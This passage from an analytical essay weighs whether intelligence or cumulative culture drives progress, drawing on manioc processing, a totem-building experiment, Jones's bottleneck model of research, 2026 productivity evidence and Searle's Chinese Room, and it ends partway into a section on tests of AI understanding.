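Boyd and colleagues also describe how hunters in West Greenland came to put keels on their kayaks. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, wanted to shoot from his kayak, but it veered off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He tried trailing a line behind it, which didn't help, and then a partly submerged wooden plate, copied from the rudders of European ships. The plate was noisy and often came loose. Younger hunters imitated him but made even worse rudders, which they hid below the waterline out of embarrassment. There the plates worked as keels and held the kayaks steady. Reimer had defined the problem and searched for a solution much as Newell and Simon would expect, but the successful design also owed something to European ships and to the younger hunters' embarrassment.

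### Bitter manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that feeds hundreds of millions of people, but its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Joseph Henrich, who co-wrote the cultural niche paper, uses the preparation of manioc as his main example of a solution that nobody needed to understand. In an extract from his 2015 book, included in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, he describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon do it. Women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

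Boiling manioc would by itself remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but it would leave enough cyanide to cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis in people who ate it for years. Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the traditional procedure is meant to remove the bitterness, and drops the steps that seem unnecessary. Her food tastes fine and she has more time for her children, but years later her family falls ill, and she has no obvious way to connect this with the manioc. Henrich concludes that people often do better to trust an inherited practice than their own reasoning.

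In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin doubt that Tukanoan women are acting on faith. The early, laborious steps have obvious benefits, because they reduce bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. Only the waiting remains to be explained, and it takes little effort. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose cyanide measurements Henrich relies on, whether waiting affected the taste. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that people prefer. The women may therefore have a good reason to wait, even if that reason isn't their health. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans might have started waiting out of conformity and come to like the result. They suggest giving people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait to see which they prefer.

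The manioc case shows that a population can solve a chemical problem without knowing any chemistry. It doesn't show that the people who developed the method did so without intelligence, since nobody recorded how they did it. People who depend on manioc also don't always eat it safely. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* (2024) describes konzo, a sudden paralysis of the legs that researchers associate with a diet of bitter manioc, and reports many cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Modern researchers identified the cyanide and measured how much of it each step removes, so health workers can tell which short cuts are dangerous, which they couldn't do from tradition alone.

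### The totem experiment

These cases don't compare more and less intelligent problem-solvers who have the same access to other people's knowledge, which is the comparison step 2 most needs. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd made one in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015). They recruited 300 students to play a 45-minute computer game whose aim was to build a valuable totem pole. Players began with six raw materials and could combine up to four items at a time, including repeats. Most combinations produced nothing, but some produced a new item that players could use in later combinations. Even a basic log for the totem required at least eight such discoveries.

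With six materials there are 6 + 21 + 56 + 126 = 209 possible combinations of one to four items. After four discoveries there are 1,000, so a player can't get far by trying everything. Some students played alone, and others played in groups where they could see the other members' discoveries and scores. Most groups could also see how the others had made each item, but in one version they saw only the finished items. Derex and Boyd also ran the game with bots that tried combinations at random.

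| Players | Built a totem | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 18% | 181 |
| People in groups of three | 70% | 774 |
| People in groups of six | 87% | 1,461 |
| People in groups of six, finished items only | 65% | 654 |
| People in groups of six, partly connected | 100% | 1,275 |
| Bots alone | None | 51 |
| Bots in groups of six | Almost none | 99 |

The results support both accounts. People in groups of six scored eight times as much as people alone, as the cultural niche account predicts. But people alone scored nearly twice as much as groups of bots, so sharing information was worth little to players who couldn't reason about it. On their first attempts, sixty students playing alone tried only 20 different combinations between them, out of a possible 209. All 20 failed, but the students were clearly reasoning about which combinations seemed sensible.

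Whether intelligence or sharing seems to contribute more depends on the order in which they are added. Bots alone score 51 points. Adding human reasoning raises the score by 130 points and then adding sharing raises it by another 1,280, so sharing seems to account for most of the gain. In the opposite order, sharing among bots adds 48 points and human reasoning then adds 1,362, so intelligence seems to account for nearly all of it. Each adds far more when the other is present, so it makes no sense to divide the credit between them.

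Sharing helped the groups of six beyond the extra searching that six people can do. The best of the 60 people who played alone scored 1,250, and 70% of those in the fully connected groups of six scored at least that much. The comparison between people and bots is less secure, because the bots searched at random, which is a very low standard. The students also came from a society that already had axes and paintbrushes, so some of what looks like reasoning in the game was probably inherited knowledge. Derex and Boyd expect the gap between people and bots to shrink in tasks where everyday intuitions help less, such as building a kayak.

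### When intelligent individuals should copy

If intelligence and culture work together, we also need to know how often people should use their own intelligence. Elena Miu and Thomas Morgan studied this with a simulation in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* (2020). Each simulated agent had a technique with ten steps and ten options for each step, which makes ten billion possible techniques. In easy tasks the agents could choose each step almost independently, while in hard tasks the value of an option depended heavily on earlier choices, much as the right baking time depends on the dough.

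The agents differed in foresight. The least intelligent compared ten options at a time and ignored how a choice would affect later steps, while the most intelligent could compare up to 1,000 combinations at once. The agents also learned from the previous generation in three ways:

- In refinement, an agent copied one predecessor's technique and used its own foresight to improve it.
- In recombination, it assembled a technique from the steps of several predecessors, favouring the successful ones, and did no reasoning of its own.
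- In the combined method, it recombined first and then refined the result.

Foresight helped more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Among agents using the combined method, the most intelligent did 55% better than the least intelligent on hard tasks, but only 10% better on easy ones. Yet on hard tasks, the most intelligent agents did 12% better still if they used foresight only in the first generation and their descendants just recombined the results. On easy tasks, they did 2% better by refining in every generation.

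Miu and Morgan attribute this to a loss of variety. Agents that recombined and then refined soon converged on nearly identical techniques. Often a better technique existed, but reaching it required changing several steps at once, and by then no agent had the right pieces to copy. Recombination kept more of the pieces in circulation and gradually removed those that worked badly with others.

Miu and Morgan present the result as a middle ground between Pinker and his critics. The tasks were invented, and they expect a mixture of agents who refine and agents who recombine to do better than either kind alone. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024) fits that expectation. In its tournament between learning strategies, the best entries assessed when trying to improve something was likely to be worthwhile. An optimist could also object that the cleverest agents in the simulation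 were not very clever. An agent that could compare all ten billion techniques would pick the best one and wouldn't need anyone else's. But ten more steps would multiply the number of techniques by another ten billion, and most practical problems don't come with a complete list of options.

Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, also treat individual intelligence and social learning as complements. When a good new technique is rare, people have little chance to copy it, so individual creativity matters most. Once there are several versions to compare, choosing the best one matters more than creativity. They argue that modest intelligence, applied by a whole population over generations, can produce things far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent.

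### The timing of economic growth

If intelligence were the main cause of progress, progress should follow changes in intelligence. In prehistory it didn't follow them closely. Derex and Boyd point out that the great increases in technological complexity came long after anatomically modern humans appeared. The mismatch is even clearer in economic history.

Andreessen wrote in 2023 that humans had used their intelligence to raise living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Economic historians estimate a far smaller rise. Angus Maddison, who compiled the best-known long-run figures, put average world income per person at a little under $500 a year in AD 1, under $700 in 1820 and about $6,500 in 2003, all in 1990 dollars. If everyone 4,000 years ago lived on $400 a year, which he took as roughly the minimum for subsistence, average income had risen about sixteenfold by 2003. A 10,000-fold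 rise would mean that they lived on 65 cents a year. The ancient figures involve a lot of guesswork, but they can't be wrong by that much, because people with so little income would have died.

Andreessen's figure is more plausible for some goods. The economist William Nordhaus calculated in the 1990s that an hour's work bought tens of thousands of times as much artificial light as it had two centuries earlier, and ordinary income figures capture such improvements poorly. Total world output has also risen far more than income per person, because the population is more than a hundred times larger than it was 4,000 years ago. But cheaper light does not make people's lives 10,000 times better, and population growth can raise total output without raising living standards.

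The timing is a bigger problem for step 2 than the exaggeration is. On Maddison's figures, average income rose by less than half in the 18 centuries before 1820 and then almost tenfold in the next two. Seven or eight generations are too few for human brains to have evolved much. Intelligence test scores rose during the twentieth century, but income growth had begun well before then, and better schooling and nutrition may have caused much of the rise in scores. Meanwhile, people burned much more coal, printed more books, founded scientific societies, traded over longer distances and sent more children to school. Economic historians still disagree about which of these changes mattered most.

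This shows that an increase in natural intelligence did not cause modern growth, but not that such an increase would have been useless. Suppose that output is *I* × *K*, where *I* is the average person's intelligence and *K* is everything else, including accumulated knowledge and machines. If *I* stays the same while *K* grows tenfold, output grows tenfold, and a historian would rightly attribute all of the growth to *K*. Doubling *I* would still double output. An optimist can therefore accept that rising intelligence did not cause modern growth and argue that AI will finally increase *I*. Whether output really is the product of these two factors, or some other bottleneck would prevent most of the gain, is a question about step 3.

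### AI as a participant in cumulative culture

AI systems build on what people have already learned, so the evidence against the lone genius weakens the case for optimism about AI less than it first appears to. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out. In this respect, these systems resemble Amundsen after his first winter learning from the Netsilik more than they resemble Franklin's crew. Someone who believes that human success came mostly from culture therefore has a reason to expect a lot from a machine that can absorb more of it than any person could.

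What a model learns depends on what people have recorded. Franklin had an extensive library, but his men still didn't learn to hunt seals through the ice. Much practical skill in laboratories, workshops and hospitals also passes from person to person without anyone writing it down. The students who saw only other players' finished items scored less than half as much as those who also saw the methods. A model is in a somewhat similar position when it reads thousands of published results but little about the failed attempts and hands-on tricks that led to them.

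AI also adds many new minds, which should help if larger groups accumulate more knowledge. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) reviews experiments in which they did. Computers can store and copy what one system has learned almost without error. Miu and Morgan found that frequent copying errors did the most harm to agents that relied on recombination alone. The Polar Inuit lost their kayaks because too few people knew how to make them, and a digital record with copies in many places is much harder to lose.

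A population of copies is limited by its lack of variety. Suppose a researcher or a model has a 10% chance of finding the right approach to a problem. If ten researchers think independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If ten copies of the model all make the same attempt, the chance is still 10%. Real copies fall in between, because a model's output is partly random and users can give each copy different instructions.

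Some evidence suggests that AI already narrows the range of people's ideas. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch compared ideas that people produced with and without the chatbot. Asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine ChatGPT users independently gave their toys the same name. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined more than 40 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics in AI-assisted research as a whole was about 5% narrower. The link between AI use and narrower topics is a correlation, and much of the research used specialised tools older than today's language models. Scientists may have turned to AI in fields that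 already had plenty of data, which would narrow the range of topics even if the tools themselves suggested varied ideas.

The totem experiment suggests one way to keep more variety. In the partly connected groups, six people worked in smaller, partly independent subgroups. All of them built a totem, compared with 87% in the fully connected groups, although their average score was slightly lower. Derex and Boyd think the subgroups explored more possibilities before sharing their findings. Developers could organise AI agents similarly, letting teams work separately before they compare results. They could also use models from different companies, though these are trained on much of the same text and may share the same blind spots. Human researchers who attempt a problem before consulting a model would add ideas from outside that text, including some from handling the materials.

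## How much progress additional intelligence brings

If output is the product *I* × *K*, doubling *I* doubles output no matter how much intelligence there already is. Step 3 of the optimistic argument is most secure in that case. But the returns to intelligence, meaning how much progress speeds up when intelligence increases and other inputs stay the same, could be much lower. Amodei compares this to an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once every plane has a pilot, more pilots achieve little because planes are the bottleneck.

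Amodei recommends asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and on what timescale. He denies that intelligence is magic, but he also rejects the view that progress depends so heavily on data and social conditions that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

### Five limiting factors

Amodei lists five things that can hold progress back however intelligent the researchers are:

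- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many projects need a series of experiments in which each depends on the one before.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are so unpredictable that even a far better mind could forecast them only slightly further ahead.
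- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and misplaced fears have held back technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation that erases information uses some minimum amount of energy.

Intrinsic complexity can be a severe limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast grows e-fold, or about 2.7 times, each day. An initial error of *ε* becomes *ε* × e^*t* after *t* days, so it takes ln(*L*/*ε*) days to reach the size *L* at which the forecast is useless. If meteorologists measured the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately, the forecast would stay useful for ln(1,000) more days, or about a week. Another thousandfold improvement would add only about one more week.

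Chaos rules out detailed forecasts but not every useful kind of knowledge. Sometimes the intelligent response to an unpredictable system is to find a solution that doesn't need a forecast. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in a given town on a given day next July, but Europeans know that July will be warmer than January, and a builder can make a roof that keeps the rain out whenever it comes.

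### The case for high returns in biology

Amodei thinks that returns to intelligence are high even in biology, where experiments are slow, data are poor and the systems studied are very complex. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure living things or intervene in them, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. One example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast.

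He offers several pieces of evidence. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects often had little funding, and most did not depend on one another, so more researchers could have pursued many of them at once.

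This is suggestive, but it has other explanations. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets a better laboratory and first pick of the students, which makes a second discovery more likely. CRISPR's potential is also much easier to see in hindsight. In the 1990s it was one of many curiosities in bacteria, and finding out which were useful took experiments. Still, a researcher who could connect far more of the existing literature would have had a better chance of picking it out.

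Amodei distinguishes between doing more research at once and finishing any one project sooner. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Millions of AI researchers could work on thousands of projects side by side, but each project would still need a minimum number of experiments, and each experiment takes time.

He also thinks better drugs would shorten clinical trials, which are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. He says the average cancer drug extends life by a few months. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls roughly with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. A drug to slow ageing would be harder to test unless researchers found a reliable early sign of its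 main effect, which would take decades to appear.

Even if discoveries come ten times as fast, the effect on biology as a whole depends on how they combine with everything else. Suppose discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old speed. If the two halves add up, biology moves 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast. But if every advance needs a discovery and then follow-up work that used to take just as long, the time for each advance falls from 1 to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and biology moves only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei still forecasts close to a tenfold speedup because he thinks most of the other progress follows from the discoveries.

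### A model of research with bottlenecks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) built a mathematical model that treats research as a large set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. People can do all of the tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them. In this model, the effect of better AI depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and a bottleneck parameter, θ (theta).

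If *r* is the output of a task, the rate of progress is proportional to (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ). Different values of θ give different kinds of average. Suppose that there are two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and that AI raises the output of one of them to 100:

| θ | Kind of average | Combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary (arithmetic) mean | 50.5 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 10 |
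| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.98 |
| −∞ | The lower of the two | 1 |

When θ is 0, the tasks combine much like the factors in *I* × *K*, and improving one of them can raise the combined output without limit. When θ is −1, the combined output stays below 2, however large the first task's output becomes.

Jones assumes that a research team has a fixed budget and divides it between tasks so as to make the fastest progress. For θ = −1, his equations simplify to

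rate of progress = constant × *D* / *S*²,

where *D* is the budget and *S* is the sum, over all tasks, of the square root of the cost of one unit of output. Each task's share of *S* is also its share of the spending. In official figures from the United States and other rich countries, pay accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so Jones takes the machines' share as one-third. If *S* starts at 1, machine tasks contribute 1/3 and human tasks 2/3.

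Now suppose machines become 100 times as productive. The cost of their output falls to 1/100 and its square root to 1/10, so their contribution to *S* falls from 1/3 to 1/30. *S* is now 1/30 + 2/3 = 0.7, and progress is 1/0.7² = 2.04 times as fast. If machines become infinitely productive, their contribution falls to zero, *S* is 2/3, and progress is 1/(2/3)² = 2.25 times as fast. Going from a hundredfold improvement to an infinite one speeds progress by only another 10%.

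Even 2.25 may be too high, because much of the non-labour third is spent on buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI did only half of the machine tasks, with infinite productivity at that half, *S* would be 5/6 and progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

Progress can be much faster if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. If infinitely productive machines take over 25% of those tasks, people's contribution to *S* falls to 0.75 × 2/3 = 1/2, and progress is four times as fast. If they take over 90%, it falls to 0.1 × 2/3 = 1/15, and progress is 225 times as fast. The middle column below shows the results of a hundredfold rise in productivity, assuming machines did half of all research tasks to begin with.

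| Human tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines are 100 times as productive | Speed-up if machines are infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.04 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 59 | 225 |

On these figures, an AI that is good at 90% of the human tasks is better than one that is infinitely good at a quarter of them. A tenfold speed-up, which is roughly what Amodei predicts for biology, would require AI to take over slightly more than half of the tasks. Amodei assumes it will do more than that, since he imagines AI performing, directing and improving nearly everything biologists do. But he includes cases where an AI tells a person which experiment to run, and in Jones's terms running that experiment is still a human task. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly over how much laboratory work robots will do or better methods will make unnecessary.

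Jones expects the progress from additional intelligence to vary by field. Nearly all the work in software design and pure mathematics, where AI has already proved famous conjectures, is thinking. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments, so he thinks even a superintelligence might speed them up only modestly.

### How firm the numbers are

Jones assumes that the research budget, wages, the price of machines, the skill of human researchers and the list of tasks all stay fixed. He defends fixed prices by noting that research is only about 3% of the economy. That is reasonable while AI's effects are small. But if AI made society twice as rich, governments and companies could double their research budgets, which would double the initial rate of progress in the model.

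Some of these assumptions favour the optimist. The multiples describe only the first effect of better AI, and progress may become harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. New tools can also add to the list of tasks. Jones notes that this is partly why people still do a large share of the important work in particle physics, even though computers transformed its calculations.

The value of θ matters even more. Jones takes it from his earlier research with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, where they estimated it separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in every field, and about −1 in the median one. But they estimated it by comparing different combinations of people, not different machines, and a weak colleague may hold back a team in a different way from a slow laboratory procedure. If θ were −1/2, infinitely productive machines would make progress 3.4 times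 as fast without further automation, and 3,375 times as fast if they took over 90% of the tasks humans still do. If θ were −∞, the figures would be 1.5 and 15.

Jones also notes that his computer takes a minute to do a large statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that superhuman performance at one task can leave most of the bottlenecks in place, but much weaker evidence about a system that can do most of the tasks, because nobody has had one before.

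Besides bottlenecks in research, other diseases limit how much curing one disease can extend life. Someone who survives cancer can still die of heart disease or develop dementia, so extending life greatly requires progress on many diseases at once. But even a modest speed-up brings large benefits if it lasts. At 1.8% growth a year, living standards rise about 15-fold in 150 years. If AI raised growth by 44%, to 2.6%, as in Jones's more cautious example, they would rise nearly 50-fold. Strong bottlenecks are therefore compatible with optimism about large benefits over a century, but not with the expectation that most diseases will disappear within ten years.

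### Saturation in the wider economy

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), a Brookings Institution working paper, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. It divides the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything a person could do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything that needs a body or a machine in a particular place. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they require. Better lesson plans help a teacher, but someone still has to manage the class. Pupils in American school districts that taught online during the pandemic did significantly worse.

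They call the result intelligence saturation. If the two sectors are complements, meaning each needs the other, then adding intelligence while physical output stays the same brings smaller and smaller gains, and total output levels off. They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one sector can replace the other, at 0.6. Any value below 1 makes total output level off in this way.

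The limit on output may be quite high. With an elasticity of 0.6, their formula implies that unlimited intelligence could multiply output by *s*^(−1.5), where *s* is the physical sector's initial share of income. Manual occupations receive about 30% of American earnings, and if *s* were 0.3, output could rise about sixfold before levelling off. If including surgery, teaching and other in-person work raised *s* to 0.5, output could rise 2.8-fold. Both gains would be enormous, but they would fall short of the unlimited growth that some AI researchers predict.

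Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between the two sectors. Kording and Marinescu borrowed 0.6 from studies of how American manufacturers substitute machines for workers. If the true value is above 1, output does not saturate and can keep rising as long as AI improves. They suggest that the underlying disagreement between economists and AI experts is about this value, and that new technology could raise it by turning physical tasks into virtual ones.

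Kording and Marinescu's evidence from past increases in intelligence is mixed. Among the top 3% of earners, those who earn more have slightly lower cognitive ability on average. But one person's earnings in a society full of other clever people don't measure how much everyone would gain if the whole society became cleverer. Information technology is a closer comparison. At its height, in the 1990s and 2000s, it added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth, even though computers improved enormously. One extra percentage point a year for two decades would still make people about 22% richer. They also cite surveys from 2024 in which American users of generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working time, but the systems available then were much weaker than those of 2026.

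### Adoption and institutions

Even a perfect invention brings no benefit until people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a normal technology, think the speed of adoption will determine how quickly AI brings benefits. They distinguish three stages. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, training a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion.

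In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan estimates that about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. He puts the resulting rise in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI makes an hour of assisted work about 25% more productive. On those figures, the economy would gain more if people used AI for ten times as many hours than if AI became twice as useful in the hours they already use it.

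Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big improvements came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around small motors for individual machines. He also thinks slow adoption can slow invention. AI developers have already used most of the text on the internet, so future systems will have to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on the road.

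The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because a sufficiently capable AI might help redesign a factory around itself, which an electric motor could not do. But even with a better plan, someone would still have to pay for new buildings or persuade a hospital's staff to change how they work. Slow adoption is a weaker objection to Amodei's hopes for medicine than to forecasts of rapid growth in the whole economy because, as he points out, doctors generally do use a drug once it exists.

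### Working around bottlenecks

Economists usually estimate the returns to an input by holding the others fixed, but intelligent people try to remove bottlenecks. Amodei expects the other factors to limit AI heavily at first and less over time, as AI finds ways around them. It might design a laboratory test that replaces an experiment on animals, help physicists build a bigger accelerator, or suggest a better system of clinical trials. He regards only some limits, such as the laws of physics, as absolute.

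Suppose a project needs ten experiments in sequence, each taking six months, and researchers spend a month after each one deciding what to do next. The project takes 70 months. An AI that did the thinking instantly would cut this only to 60. But if the AI also designed experiments so informative that three were enough, the project would finish in 18 months, almost four times as fast, without any experiment running faster.

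This reply to the argument from bottlenecks is strongest where there is another way to get the same result. AlphaFold could replace much laboratory work because biologists had already collected enough protein structures for it to learn from. Jones notes that AlphaFold did not greatly speed up drug design overall, because finding a protein's shape is only one step in making a drug. To remove the next bottleneck, researchers would need similar success at predicting whether a drug is safe, and they may not have the data for that.

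AI could also automate the remaining tasks, including physical ones. In Jones's model, each task AI automates removes part of the bottleneck, and the last few make the most difference. At infinite productivity, automating 99% of human tasks instead of 90% raises the ceiling from 225 times to 22,500 times. Kording and Marinescu are less hopeful about physical tasks, because robots get cheaper much more slowly than computing. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, while the cost of having AI do a given task has recently halved about every six months.

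In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding argues that removing one bottleneck exposes another. If a million times as many agents worked on better software, he says, hardware and energy would soon run short, and further progress would depend on expanding the whole economy. He adds that most machines and power plants already reach 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so engineers cannot double their efficiency more than a couple of times. This is a good argument against unlimited growth from efficiency alone. It doesn't rule out building many more machines, and it has little bearing on medicine, because discovering a vaccine doesn't require more efficient power plants.

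How quickly AI can remove the bottlenecks therefore matters as much as whether it can. If a new laboratory takes five years to build, AI may eventually make biology ten times as fast, but not in the first year. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years depends on most of the workarounds being in place early in that period.

### Evidence from 2026

So far, AI has had no obvious effect on productivity in the American economy as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026), and in December it raised the figure to 2.4% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The average since 1947 is 2.2%. Growth averaged 1.5% a year in the 12 years before late 2019 and has averaged 2.3% since, but the later period began three years before the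 release of ChatGPT.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but they are weak evidence about the returns to intelligence. Ordinary fluctuations in productivity growth could easily hide an effect as small as Narayanan's estimate. Nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI, and a drug that AI helped discover in 2026 may not reach patients for years.

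AI companies are a better place to look for an early effect, because their researchers use AI heavily and do much of their work on computers. Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026. According to Decrypt's account, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

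The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the October finding compares recent progress with the earlier trend, while Kavukcuoglu may have been comparing it with what the lab could have done without AI. If progress was becoming harder, AI could have helped a great deal while only keeping progress on trend. But Kavukcuoglu was giving an opinion in an interview, not a measurement, and he has a commercial interest in a favourable answer.

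Evidence from Anthropic is more favourable to the optimist. The evaluation organisation METR studied the company's research with unusual access. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. They add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

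Figures for how much faster people write code can also exaggerate the effect on research. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that coding may speed up much more than research does when other work is the bottleneck, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If researchers spend half their time on code and half on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding would only double the pace. AI research also needs computing power to test new ideas, and companies have been buying much more of it. If research speeds up while AI assistance and computing power are both growing, the speed-up alone doesn't show how much intelligence contributed.

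A doubling at an AI company would also not imply a doubling in medicine. Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report in which Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that scientists were using AI a great deal but it was helping less in the laboratory. Jones would expect this, because software engineers can test a new program in minutes, while a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow.

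## Whether solving a problem requires understanding it

People who forecast how much AI will speed up research count results, such as drugs and theorems. They count a correct answer the same whether or not any person or machine understands why it is correct. Many critics of AI object that solving a problem is not the same as understanding it. Their objection combines three questions: whether an AI system understands what it is doing, whether people understand the solutions it gives them, and whether the promised benefits depend on either. To understand something is to grasp why it is so, and people usually show that they understand it by explaining it and applying it to new cases.

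### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that no computer understands anything merely because it runs the right program. He imagined himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and a manual in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the manual to choose which characters to send back, based only on the shapes of the incoming ones. The manual is so good that his replies read like a native speaker's, yet he has no idea what any of them mean. A computer also just follows rules for turning some symbols into others, so Searle concluded that it understands no more than he does.

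Defenders of AI usually answer with the systems reply. Searle does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody thinks a processor understands anything by itself. Any understanding would belong to the whole system of man, manual and notes, just as a person can understand a joke although none of their brain cells does. Searle answered that he could memorise the manual and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and the characters would still mean nothing to him. But perhaps his brain would be running two systems, and the English-speaking one would not know what the other understood.

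The story also leaves out how much work the man would have to do. If a language model performs a trillion arithmetic operations for each word, a person doing one a second would need about 32,000 years to produce a single word. Imagining oneself in the man's place is therefore a poor way to judge what the whole system might understand.

Even if Searle is right, his argument barely weakens the case for optimism. He stipulated that the room's replies are as good as a native speaker's. A room that met the same standard in medicine would make the same diagnoses as an excellent doctor and help as many patients. His argument implies that step 1, the definition of intelligence as problem-solving, leaves out something people value, but not that machines will solve fewer problems.

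A more recent version of the argument does predict failures. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe a language model's output as a random walk through a network of words, where each step depends on the text so far and on statistics from the training data. They argue that nothing in this procedure separates true continuations from false ones, so false statements are a normal product of it. They also think that larger models are more convincing but don't know any more than smaller ones. In one of their examples, a model reads the transcript of a quarrel and mistakes a threat for a neutral remark because it can't hear the speaker's voice.

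The systems reply applies here too. Someone could describe a mathematician as a mass of cells exchanging chemicals, and nothing in the chemistry of a single cell separates valid proofs from invalid ones. The description of models given by Quattrociocchi and colleagues is also more accurate for a model trained only to predict text than for one later rewarded for correct answers. That extra training does favour true continuations, at least where a computer can check them. Experiments are needed to test whether models fail in the ways that Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect.

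### Two tests from 2025

If understanding is the ability to explain and to handle new cases, researchers can test for it, as teachers do with examinations, without first settling the dispute about the Chinese Room. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that examinations work because people misunderstand in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake. If models misunderstand in ways that people never do, they can pass the same examination without grasping the concept.

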